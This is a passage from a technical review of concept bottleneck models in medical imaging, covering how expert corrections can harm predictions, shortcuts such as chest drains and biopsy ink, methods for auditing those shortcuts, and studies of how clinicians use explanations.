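Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localisation, don't rule out intervention harm. Verghese and colleagues prove that this harm has no upper bound, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency fails by an arbitrarily small amount. Their proof constructs a model whose unnamed activation compensates for the concept detector's errors.

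The same construction works with skin lesions. Suppose a lesion's true urgency is 1 point for streaks plus 10 points for an ulcer, and "ulcer" isn't on the list of concepts. Each sign is present in half the lesions, independently of the other. The streaks detector gives a yes-or-no score and is wrong on 1% of lesions. The model has one unnamed activation, $z$, which is 1 if either the streaks score is "yes" or the lesion has an ulcer, but not both, and 0 otherwise. The label predictor can therefore recover whether there is an ulcer by comparing $z$ with the streaks score, even when that score is wrong, because $z$ was computed from the same wrong score.

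The table shows the lesions on which the detector is wrong.

| Streaks | Ulcer | Streaks score | $z$ | True urgency | Predicted urgency | Prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

If the clinic takes a biopsy at 5 points or more, the correction changes the model's decision from right to wrong in all four rows. In the first row, a dermatologist correctly marks streaks as absent, but $z$ is still 1, so the label predictor now infers an ulcer.

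Across all lesions, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. In general, if the detector is wrong with probability $p$ and the unlisted sign is worth $b$ points, the error rises from $p$ to $b^2p$. Increasing $b$ can make the harm arbitrarily large, and reducing $p$ brings the model closer to sufficiency. In this example, $z$ is missing only 0.08 of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires.

The harm in the theorem is unlimited only because squared error is unlimited. If harm is measured by the number of wrong decisions instead, correcting yes-or-no scores can't ruin more decisions than there are images with a wrong score. The example also has only one named concept, so correcting it is the same as correcting everything. Espinosa Zarlenga's added loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, penalises errors after full correction, so it would discourage this model. The theorem refutes the claim that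 the two conditions make corrections safe, but it doesn't show that training with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ fails.

### What training on full correction leaves unfixed

Verghese and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with five named concepts and between two and 15 unlisted ones. They trained 10,500 models and tried all 120 orders in which a person could correct the five concepts. Without special training, 84% of the orders included a point at which the model did worse than before any correction. When the label depended more on the unlisted concepts, correcting all five named concepts did more harm, and harmful orders were more common. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all five improved the predictions on average, but correcting only some of them could still make the predictions worse.

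They therefore added a monotonic objective, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\Big] .$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. There are too many combinations to try, so each training step samples only a few. The penalty changes the unnamed activations and the label predictor but not the concept detector, because otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by distorting its concept scores.

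The test on real images used the bird photographs, with 80 lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction. Without either added loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still included a harmful point. Adding the monotonic objective cut that share to 51.4% and the average worst partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. All three versions identified about 78% of the birds.

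The 91.2% figure includes tiny effects, because Verghese and colleagues counted any rise in loss above 0.00000001. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct species by about 0.5% of its value, on average. The drop may have been much larger for individual birds, since the measure averages over the whole test set. Some of the "true" values were probably wrong, because they came from the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph.

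A more serious concern is that even with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, supplying 50 correct concept values barely changed the loss. The monotonic objective doesn't penalize a label predictor that ignores the concepts, so a low penalty doesn't show that a model handles corrections well. Low harm is therefore reassuring only if corrections also bring a clear benefit. These results support retraining, because a simple addition removed most of the measured harm, but they don't show that the retrained model makes good use of a doctor's knowledge.

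### Corrections on unfamiliar images

People may need to correct a model most when its images differ from the training data. As described earlier, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a CEM remains less accurate on noisy images even after full correction. They also propose a minimum standard, bounded intervenability. Once a person has supplied the true values $c_S$ of some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows those values and never sees the image:

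$$\text{accuracy after correcting } S \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[P(y \mid c_S)\big] .$$

If a model fails this test, a radiologist would do better to enter her findings into a simple calculator and ignore the model's reading of the image.

On images with random black and white specks, MixCEM was the only model with extra information that usually came close to or exceeded this standard. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on celebrity faces, two datasets with unreliable concept labels. On animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, its accuracy after corrections was up to 48 percentage points higher than the CEM's.

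Before any corrections, however, corrupting 5% of the pixels in bird images cut MixCEM's accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7% and the CEM's from 74.4% to 24.1%, with both models using a quarter of the usual concepts. An expert would have to supply much of the information the model normally gets from the image.

The same researchers also tested shortcuts with the bird images in which each species has its own scenery during training. They shortened the concept list, removed the link between species and scenery, and corrected every concept. MixCEM was then more than 10 points more accurate than a CEM trained with simulated corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this advantage to the part of each concept's vector that is the same for every image and so can't carry information about the background.

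This is strong evidence for the sceptics' worry about leakage, because it suggests that a model can keep using a shortcut even after an expert has corrected every concept. A strict CBM avoids this problem but is limited to the concepts on its list.

### When a corrected model beats a black box

Whether correction is worth the effort also depends on how well an ordinary network would do. Skirzyński and colleagues compared concept-based models with ordinary networks on artificial images of two types of robot, Glorps and Drents. A known rule based on body features, such as head shape and whether the robot has knees, largely determines the type. Feet are either flat or pointy but come in ten variants, and the training images show only six of them.

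An ordinary network classified 88% of the test robots correctly. A CBM that used the seven concepts in the true rule classified 84.5% correctly, partly because its knee detector did no better than guessing. With at most one perfect correction per robot, the CBM's accuracy rose to 91.8%. Correcting every uncertain concept added only 0.2 points.

This is the clearest result in the supporters' favour, since one correction per image was enough to beat the black box. But it requires the right list of concepts and someone who always corrects them accurately. The procedure also chose which concepts to correct by how likely they were to change the decision.

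The researchers then replaced the concept for foot shape with separate concepts for the six variants in the training images, as an annotator who had seen only those images might do. The table shows the accuracy of four kinds of model with perfect corrections. ProbCBM represents each concept as a spread of possible vectors, and ECBM learns concepts and labels together.

| Model | No correction | At most one | At most three | All uncertain concepts |
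|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 85.8% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 74.0% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

None of them clearly beat the ordinary network. For the standard CBM, this was because 40% of the robots in the test set had one of the four unfamiliar feet. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so no correction can record whether their feet are flat or pointy. After full correction, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

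The other three models also receive information from outside the concepts, so in principle they could have recognised the unfamiliar feet. Skirzyński and colleagues traced each model's failure to its design. The CEM's vectors contained the missing foot shape, since a probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet identified it with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, and the CEM's label predictor had learned only from familiar feet.

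In ProbCBM, a correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a standard vector for "present" or "absent". If the detector can't recognise a concept, these two vectors are nearly identical, so the correction discards information from the image and adds almost nothing. That is why ProbCBM got worse after a few true corrections. Verghese and colleagues found the same pattern of partial harm in hybrid CBMs. In ECBM, by contrast, learning an incomplete list of concepts damaged the model's internal description of the image. Removing the concepts from its training raised its accuracy by 8 points.

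Building in knowledge can also weaken this safeguard. The true rule gives knees a negative weight, but a developer might reasonably forbid that, since both types of robot can have knees and the detector can't recognise them. The weight then becomes zero, so correcting the knee concept no longer affects the decision, even though a person can contribute most where the detector is worst. Training accuracy drops only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and before corrections the restricted model does better on the test images. But correcting every concept then raises its accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 without the restriction.

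### When the concepts come from a machine

Correcting concepts made the standard CBM less accurate when a model had labeled or chosen the concepts. Perfect corrections reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6% with concept labels from CLIP, and from 72.7% to 64.1% with concepts chosen by a language model.

To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. This didn't change any of the model's answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the label predictor must have relied on leakage in the exact scores. They saw the same drop on two real datasets. A developer can run this check without consulting an expert.

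The CEM's accuracy stayed at about 85% on both lists, but this doesn't mean that correction worked, because the procedure selected only about 5% of the robots for correction.

### Using corrections to save work

A model can also save work by handling easy cases and passing the rest to a person. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with images of completed Sudoku boards, which are valid if every row, column and block contains each digit once. This gives 27 concepts, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. Each model had to be 99% accurate on the boards it decided. The measure of work saved is

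$$\text{share of boards decided} \;-\; \text{average share of concepts a person checked per board} .$$

| Model and image quality | No checks | Up to three checks per deferred board | All concepts checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, clear | 2.6% | – | – |
| Standard CBM, clear | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% |
| CEM, clear | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary network, blurry | 4.3% | – | – |
| Standard CBM, blurry | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
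| CEM, blurry | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |

Most of the concept models' very large advantage was present before anyone checked a concept. These models were trained on 27 labels per board, while the ordinary network had to learn the whole rule from one label per board. The results also varied a lot between training runs, with standard errors of up to 12 points for these two concept models.

Blurry images were a problem because small detector errors add up over 27 concepts. If each detector errs independently 1% of the time, 24% of boards have at least one error, and at a 3% error rate, 56% do. Separately, the label predictor left 38% to 49% of the deferred boards undecided in three of the four designs, even after a person had checked every concept. The 27 true values determine whether a board is valid, so a handwritten rule would have decided every one of these boards. Medical diagnoses rarely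 follow so certainly from a list of findings, and Skirzyński and colleagues expect the result to apply mainly to tasks like checking that a form is complete.

### Few corrections, and some of them wrong

Most of these results assume that every correction is right. When Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each robot concept 80% of the time, the CBM with the correct list reached 88.6% accuracy after at most one correction per robot, barely above the ordinary network's 88%. With up to three corrections, its accuracy fell to 86.6%, because the expert's additional mistakes lowered it more than the additional correct answers raised it.

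An expert's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much their corrections will help. A language model and the simulated expert both answered about 80% of the concepts correctly, but the language model achieved only 11% of the improvement that perfect corrections brought, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. Most of the language model's mistakes were about knees, the concept that most needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the results swapped too. Corrections could fail in the same way in a hospital if a finding is hard for both the detector and the radiologist to see, or if both infer it from another finding that usually accompanies it.

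One solution is to ask the expert only when her answer is likely to help. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model that can either predict a concept or pass it to a person. A wrong prediction costs 1, and asking the person costs $\lambda$, plus 1 if she is wrong. The model should therefore ask when

$$P(\text{model wrong}) > \lambda + P(\text{person wrong}) .$$

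If the expert is wrong 20% of the time and the penalty for consulting them is 0.05, the rule should refer to them any concept on which the model's chance of error exceeds 25%. For the robots, this would include knees and leave out concepts the detector recognises well. But the rule treats each concept separately, so it reduces concept errors without checking whether a correction improves the decision. Pugnana and colleagues also tested it with simulated answers about concepts, not with experts at work.

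Real people correct fewer concept scores, and do so less accurately, than most simulations assume. In the study by Bogani and colleagues, people judging emails changed 22% of the wrong concept scores and 9% of the correct ones, compared with the 33% and 5% mentioned earlier for sparrows. If a detector were right 90% of the time, then at those rates people judging sparrows would fix 33 of every 1,000 scores and spoil 45, while people judging emails would fix 22 and spoil 81. This estimate is pessimistic because some of the changes may have been experiments. The participants also still made the final decision themselves. They classified 88% of sparrows correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had changed none, perhaps because using the concepts made them look more closely.

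The doctors studied by Furby and colleagues made 93 changes, usually to two or three concepts per image. Of these, 48 looked like straightforward corrections. In the others, the doctors chose an intermediate value or adjusted the same concept repeatedly, apparently to see how the model would respond. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis.

A better test would give doctors time to make two or three corrections per image. For each case, they would be randomly assigned to see only the model's diagnosis, to see its concepts too, or to be able to change those concepts as well. The test would record the model's diagnosis after every change and the doctor's final diagnosis, and count right decisions that became wrong separately from wrong ones that became right. Like a good audit set, it would need many images with only one of two correlated findings.

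Such a test would have to be large, because detecting a rise in accuracy from 78% to 83% takes roughly 1,000 diagnoses per group, even if the diagnoses are independent. The study by Furby and colleagues had 120 diagnoses in total.

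## What happens in medical imaging

Along with disease, a medical image shows traces of what doctors had already concluded about the patient and what they had done about it. These traces accompany the disease in hospital archives, so a model can score well by detecting a doctor's earlier decision instead of the illness.

### Where clinical correlations come from

*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) lists the words that most helped a classifier predict each x-ray label. For fluid around the lungs, they include "atelectasis" and "compressive", because the fluid squeezes nearby lung tissue until it collapses. That link comes from the illness and should hold in any hospital. But the list also includes "thoracentesis" (draining the fluid with a needle). For pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air escaping into the chest, it includes "tube",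 "pigtail" (a kind of drain) and "VATS" (keyhole chest surgery). These words describe treatment, and a drain is plainly visible on an x-ray.

Dermatologists also leave traces in their images, often marking a lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy or putting a ruler beside it. The instrument's lens can also darken the corners of the picture. In 2023, Yan, Yu and colleagues reported in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* that, in a widely used public collection, dark corners were much more common in melanoma images than in benign ones. They also cite a model that reached an AUC of 0.73 on skin images in which every lesion was completely hidden.

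Other correlations come from the hospital or the scanner. Hospitals use different markers to show left and right on x-rays, and some x-rays are labeled "portable", which usually means the patient was too ill to go to the scanner. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard check, which compares accuracy between recorded groups such as men and women, can't find failures that depend on image properties nobody recorded.

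### A chest drain read as a collapsed lung

Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain to let the air out. Large public x-ray collections take their labels from radiology reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some positive labels therefore belong to patients who had already been treated. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found drains in most of the x-rays labelled pneumothorax. Model performance on patients without drains, who are at greater risk, was far worse than the overall results suggested.

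In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, the well-known model CheXNet also detected pneumothorax poorly in patients without chest tubes and notably better in patients with them. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* used 3,062 x-rays of patients lying down, 760 of whom had a pneumothorax. It found that in some subgroups, tubes could leave established models trained only on public data unable to distinguish patients with a pneumothorax from those without one.

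A model can score well on pneumothorax detection by recognizing chest drains, which are used to treat the condition. In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 x-rays, 100 show a pneumothorax, and 80 of those patients already have a drain. Another 45 patients have a drain but no pneumothorax. A detector that responds only to drains would find 80% of the pneumothoraces, correctly clear 95% of the other patients and be right 93.5% of the time overall, but it would miss all 20 untreated cases.

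If this detector were part of a concept model, it could be labelled "visible lung edge", after the thin line that often indicates a collapsed lung. A drain also appears as a line across the chest, so it could plausibly be mistaken for a lung edge.

| Patient | On the x-ray | Model reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless, lung collapsed, not yet treated | lung edge, no drain | no edge, no pneumothorax | missed |
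| Treated, some air left in front of the lung | drain, no visible edge | edge, pneumothorax | correct but unjustified |
| Treated, lung fully expanded again | drain, no visible edge | edge, pneumothorax | false alarm |
| Treated, lung still partly collapsed | drain and lung edge | edge, pneumothorax | correct |

The untreated patient could be harmed the most, and the model's report gives the radiologist no positive finding to check. If the hospital uses the model to decide which x-rays to read first, this patient's x-ray goes to the back of the queue. For the treated patient with air in front of the lung, a radiologist who looks for the edge will see that it isn't there. But if she corrects the score for the edge, the model's correct diagnosis changes to an incorrect one.

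The same shortcut can look like sex bias. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigated why models detected pneumothorax less well in one sex than in the other. The gap was significant with the natural distribution of chest drains but not after the researchers balanced drains across the data, which means the drains accounted for much of the gap.

One partial remedy is to mark the signs of disease in the training images. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, the researchers marked the edge of the collapsed lung. Their final model reached an AUC of 0.877, compared with at most 0.778 for the established models, and tubes skewed its predictions significantly less. It also differed from those models in design and training data, so the markings may not account for all of the improvement.

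### Planted artefacts on heart x-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts of this kind. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart and added one of three artefacts to the positive training images: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting block across the bottom. The artefact appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of these images. The test images had the same artefact in the same proportion, so accuracy did not reveal the shortcut. Accuracy rose with the proportion and was almost perfect at 100%.

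Sun and colleagues compared six kinds of explanation, all of which highlight pixels instead of naming concepts. Five were post-hoc methods, applied to a network after training. The sixth, Attri-Net, is inherently interpretable. It produces a map for each disease, and a simple classifier makes the decision from those maps. Sun and colleagues used only images whose predicted label changed when they added or removed the artefact, so they knew that the network relied on it. They then measured how much of the artefact fell within the top 10% of highlighted pixels, and whether the explanation changed when the prediction did.

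SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of the image contributes to the decision, and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was excellent at finding the tag but did poorly on the thin vertical lines, while Attri-Net was more even across the three artefacts. Gradient-based methods did poorly. One of them, Guided Backpropagation, highlighted the artefact about as much in networks that ignored it as in networks that relied on it. Adebayo and colleagues had seen similar false alarms with hospital tags.

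Sun and colleagues see this as support for inherently interpretable models in medicine. This evidence is limited because they tested only one such model and left out another that was hard to tune. The artefacts they studied also appear in specific locations, which suits heat maps. Heat maps would be less useful for showing the effect of a scan's overall brightness.

### Ranking thousands of concepts at once

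Tests of named concepts usually start with a short list of suspected concepts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests up to 20,000 common English words together with medical terms. Its method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), examines large multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text.

The examiner supplies a few hundred images without labels. For each image and each word $k$, a separate image–text model, OpenCLIP, calculates how well the two match. These matches form a list $y_k$. VCR then records the examined model's activations $A$, one row per image, and looks for the direction that best predicts the matches:

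$$\hat w_k = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert A w - y_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Scaled to length 1, this direction is the word's CAV, $v_k$. The word's importance is the average slope of the model's answer along it,

$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k ,$$

where $S$ is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant" and $a_i$ holds the activations for image $i$. TCAV would count only how often the slope is positive.

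VCR repeats these steps on resampled sets of images and keeps a word only if its score differs significantly from zero ($p < 0.0000025$ for 20,000 words). This strict threshold guards against chance findings, but p-values also shrink as the number of repetitions grows, so a significant word may not have a large effect. A full run takes about a minute and a half on one graphics card.

Janizek and colleagues first tested VCR on simple pictures with eight pairs of features, such as red/green and square/circle. They trained the open model OpenFlamingo with different correlations between features and labels, then measured each feature's true effect using a balanced set of images. The correlation between VCR's scores and the true effects was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs. VCR failed on the other two, left/right and top/bottom. This matters for x-rays because one hospital's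 marker may differ from another's mainly in its position. Heat maps are better at finding differences in position.

In the harder test, the audit images had different correlations from the training images. One feature matched the label perfectly in both sets. A spurious feature appeared in 10% of positive and 90% of negative training images, but in 80% of positive and 20% of negative audit images. A model trained this way should treat the spurious feature as evidence for "negative". VCR gave this result for 92% of 60 trained models. An audit that only correlated concepts with the model's answers gave it for 18%, because the spurious feature appeared mostly with positive answers in the audit images.

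This is good evidence that looking inside the model helps, with some reservations. Janizek and colleagues assumed the direction of the spurious feature's effect in this test instead of measuring it in each model, and some models may have ignored that feature because the other feature was enough. The correlation between the two features was also only 0.6 in the audit images. When audit and training images had similar correlations, the simpler audit did slightly better.

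### Ink, scalps and wires

The skin experiments began with the observation that adding worked examples to the prompt made a version of OpenFlamingo better at recognising malignant lesions on dark skin but worse on light skin. VCR ranked "tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) among the top signs of malignancy in every setting except light skin with worked examples. The images that best matched these words mostly showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use before a biopsy, rather than tattoos or purpura.

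Janizek and colleagues checked this by generating images of bare skin, adding four purple dots to each, and measuring the change in the log-probability of "malignant". The dots affected the model's answers in exactly the settings VCR had predicted. With worked examples in the prompt, they still had an effect for dark skin but no longer did for light skin.

In a slightly larger version of the model, the concepts "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the predicted probability of malignancy. The matching images showed faces and scalps. When Janizek and colleagues put patches of skin on those backgrounds, the predicted probability was significantly lower than on plain skin. The patches contained no lesions, so the test shows that the background affects the prediction but doesn't measure how many cancers the model would miss. Body site isn't always a shortcut, because some skin cancers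 are more common on some parts of the body.

Janizek and colleagues also asked the model to separate 200 normal chest x-rays from 200 abnormal ones. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which matched pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Patients with such wires are more likely to be ill, but the wires indicate only that a doctor thought they were ill. The researchers did not confirm this finding by editing x-rays.

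The name "wiring" is helpful because readers can tell at once that wiring is not a sign of disease. "Purpura" is much more dangerous because it is a real medical finding, and a dermatologist who saw it in an explanation might accept it without suspecting the ink. Even in the simple pictures, "empty" and "filled" were not significant, and the researchers found the right directions under "loops" and "spots" instead. Janizek and colleagues therefore treat VCR as a source of hypotheses that people have to check. VCR also needs access to a model's gradients, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually provide.

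### Telling a model what to ignore

Once an examiner has found a shortcut, developers can try to train the model not to use it. Yan, Yu and colleagues did this for skin cancer by penalising named concepts. Their program grouped the training images by the parts the network relied on and by appearance, and a person named the groups. In the largest collection, the groups included dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hairs and air pockets. The researchers then trained CAVs for these five artefacts and 12 clinical concepts, using 70 images with each concept and 70 without it. They fed the resulting scores into a new label predictor.

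The user gives a rule such as "never use rulers". Training adds a penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \Big( H_{ij}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{ij}} \sum_{c} \hat y_{ic} \Big)^2 ,$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the score of concept $j$ in image $i$, $\hat y_{ic}$ is the output for class $c$, and $H_{ij}$ is 1 for forbidden concepts and 0 for the rest. The penalty grows if a small change in a forbidden score would change the output.

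Yan and colleagues tested this on five datasets assembled from 3,576 real images. In each dataset, every training image of one class had a particular artefact, but the artefact and the class were no longer linked in the test images. The table gives accuracy for both classes together.

| Artefact and its class in training | Ordinary network | Concept scores, no rule | Concept scores with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
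| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

With dark corners, the ordinary network recognised only 23.5% of the melanomas in the test images, and the rule raised this to 85.0%. With air pockets, the rule raised recognition only from 55.8% to 60%. For rulers, the difference was well within the variation between runs. Without a rule, the model with readable concept scores was misled as easily as the ordinary network, so naming the artefact did not help on its own.

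Accuracy also depended on the label predictor. With the same penalty on dark corners, a linear predictor, which most people would find easiest to read, was right only 47.1% of the time. It may have made up for the penalized score by using other scores that carried the same information.

### An audit of pneumothorax features

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for the drain shortcut without telling their program about drains. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Because each feature is active only occasionally, people can often work out what it stands for from the images that activate it.

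Their dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They kept the 120 that best separated x-rays with pneumothorax from those without, and asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to describe each one and rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a spurious cue. It gave 38 of the 120 a score of at least 8. These included drains crossing the chest, but also the electrodes of heart monitors, text such as "portable", and the black edges of the image. With a prompt specifically about tubes and lines, 24 features scored at least 8.

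If these ratings are right, almost a third of the most useful features had nothing to do with the disease itself. But the ratings come from a language model, and a convincing description can be wrong, as with the ink labeled "purpura".

Fel and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on 576 x-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, and penalised its slope along the suspicious directions, much as Yan and colleagues had. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain was 33.3% without a penalty and 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Some versions of the penalty using the suspicious features matched or exceeded the balanced result. Penalising several directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains run at different angles and on different sides.

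The method is not fully automatic, because it needs drain labels. Fel and colleagues used these labels to balance the 600 x-rays from which they worked out the directions, and again to choose the settings. A hospital that had never considered drains could do neither. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and 56% is not much better than guessing.

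### When a radiologist judges the explanation

Another way to evaluate explanations is to ask an expert whether they make sense. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) did this in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* for XpertXAI, a CBM they built before XpertCausal. A radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the concepts for six labels. The final list had 17 concepts, including "mass", "nodule" and "enlarged heart". A program labelled 35,893 x-rays by searching radiology reports for matching phrases. XpertXAI explains each decision with its two highest-scoring concepts.

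A radiologist with over ten years' experience scored explanations of 60 x-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Three kinds of heat map, including SHAP, mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. Reports from CXR-LLaVA, a multimodal model, often missed cancers. Another CBM, XCBs, which finds its own concepts in reports, did well on cancers but often named abnormalities in healthy lungs. XpertXAI scored 3 on every healthy x-ray and most cancers, and its only regular error was confusing masses with nodules.

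XpertXAI also identified the concepts in the reports more accurately than XCBs, with an F1 score (which reflects both missed and false findings) of 0.842 against 0.799. That comparison favours XpertXAI, because it listed two concepts while XCBs listed five and so had more chances to include false ones. For predicting the label, Rafferty and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.866 against 0.740 for an ordinary network. The 0.740 can't be right as reported, because an F1 score is an average of precision and recall, and this one is higher than both.

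The radiologist's scores measure whether an explanation fits the x-ray, not whether it describes the model. If a "mass" detector responded to something that usually accompanies a mass, "mass" would still score 3 on most cancers. If a network relied on the edge of the image, an accurate heat map would highlight the edge and score 0. Sun and colleagues could tell that SHAP did well in their tests because they already knew what the network relied on.

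### Right diagnosis, wrong findings

*ReCAP* aims to make correct but unjustified diagnoses rarer. The method consults concepts one at a time and stops when it is confident enough of the diagnosis. Its concept detector may answer yes, no or "uncertain". Write $\mathcal H$ for the answers so far, $p(\mathcal H)$ for the share of cases that match them, and $p(y\mid\mathcal H)$ for the probability of diagnosis $y$ among those cases. ReCAP tries to reduce

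$$R(\mathcal H) = p(\mathcal H)^2 \Big[ 1 - \sum_y p(y \mid \mathcal H)^2 \Big] ,$$

the chance that two cases picked at random both match the answers and have different diagnoses.

Suppose the answers so far match 20% of skin lesions, half of them melanomas. Then $R = 0.04 \times 0.5 = 0.02$. If the next question splits these lesions into two equal groups, one with 90% melanomas and one with 10%, $R$ drops to $0.01 \times 0.18 = 0.0018$ whatever the answer. An equal split unrelated to melanoma would still lower $R$ to 0.005, because fewer cases would match. ReCAP therefore somewhat favors even splits. This helps when two findings are informative only in combination, since neither looks useful alone. In simulations without such pairs, favoring even splits was a disadvantage.

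At each step, ReCAP picks the concept with the lowest expected $R$. For a fixed number of questions, this achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the reduction in $R$ that the best possible strategy would achieve. The guarantee assumes that the probabilities are exact and that the detector always gives the same answer for the same image. With learned probabilities, it weakens by up to $2k\epsilon$ for $k$ questions, where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated benefit of a question. On knee x-rays, where the researchers could calculate the best strategy, ReCAP achieved at least 98.9% of that strategy's value.

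So the guarantee covers how efficiently diagnoses are separated, but not whether any reported finding is true. The evidence that findings are true comes from experiments. The table shows the share of test images whose explanation contained no wrong concept. Generative IP, the strongest earlier method on average, also proceeds one question at a time. For the standard CBM, the researchers counted only its most heavily weighted concepts, about as many as ReCAP used.

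| Images | Concepts available | Standard CBM | Generative IP | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 4 | 56.4% | 61.4% | 83.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | 7 | 25.5% | 47.1% | 73.3% |
| Skin lesions | 8 | 35.0% | 55.8% | 80.8% |
| Knee x-rays | 10 | 65.8% | 70.0% | 90.4% |
| Blood cells | 29 | 67.1% | 92.5% | 95.8% |

Among correct diagnoses, the share with at least one wrong concept fell from 27.1% for Generative IP to 9.6%. Average accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.8%, and explanations shrank from 4.7 concepts to 2.0.

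Much of the improvement comes from reporting fewer concepts, because small detector errors add up here as they did on the Sudoku boards. In the simulations, methods that reported the same number of concepts were almost equally reliable. But on blood cells, ReCAP stayed above 90% even with ten concepts while other methods declined, so it also seems to select concepts that its detector recognises well.

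ReCAP counts a concept as correct if it matches the label, so it can't detect proxies. Nobody has yet tested ReCAP with clinicians.

### What explanations do to clinicians

More reliable explanations matter only if clinicians use them well. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a doctor in obstetric training to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first without help, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanations showed which parts of the image resembled prototypes, which were parts of training images of known age.

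| | No help | Model's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

"Appropriate reliance" means relying on the model when it was more accurate than the clinician and not when it was less accurate. The model's estimate clearly helped. Adding the explanation made people slightly but significantly more confident, without significantly changing accuracy, reliance or trust. Individual results varied widely. One person's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, another's fell from 97% to 69%, and some people made larger errors with explanations than without. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

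*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) concludes that explanations can reduce trust and performance when they don't match the way a clinician reasons. That is a reasonable guess from the participants' comments, but ten people are too few to establish it, and estimating age by eye was an unfamiliar task for them.

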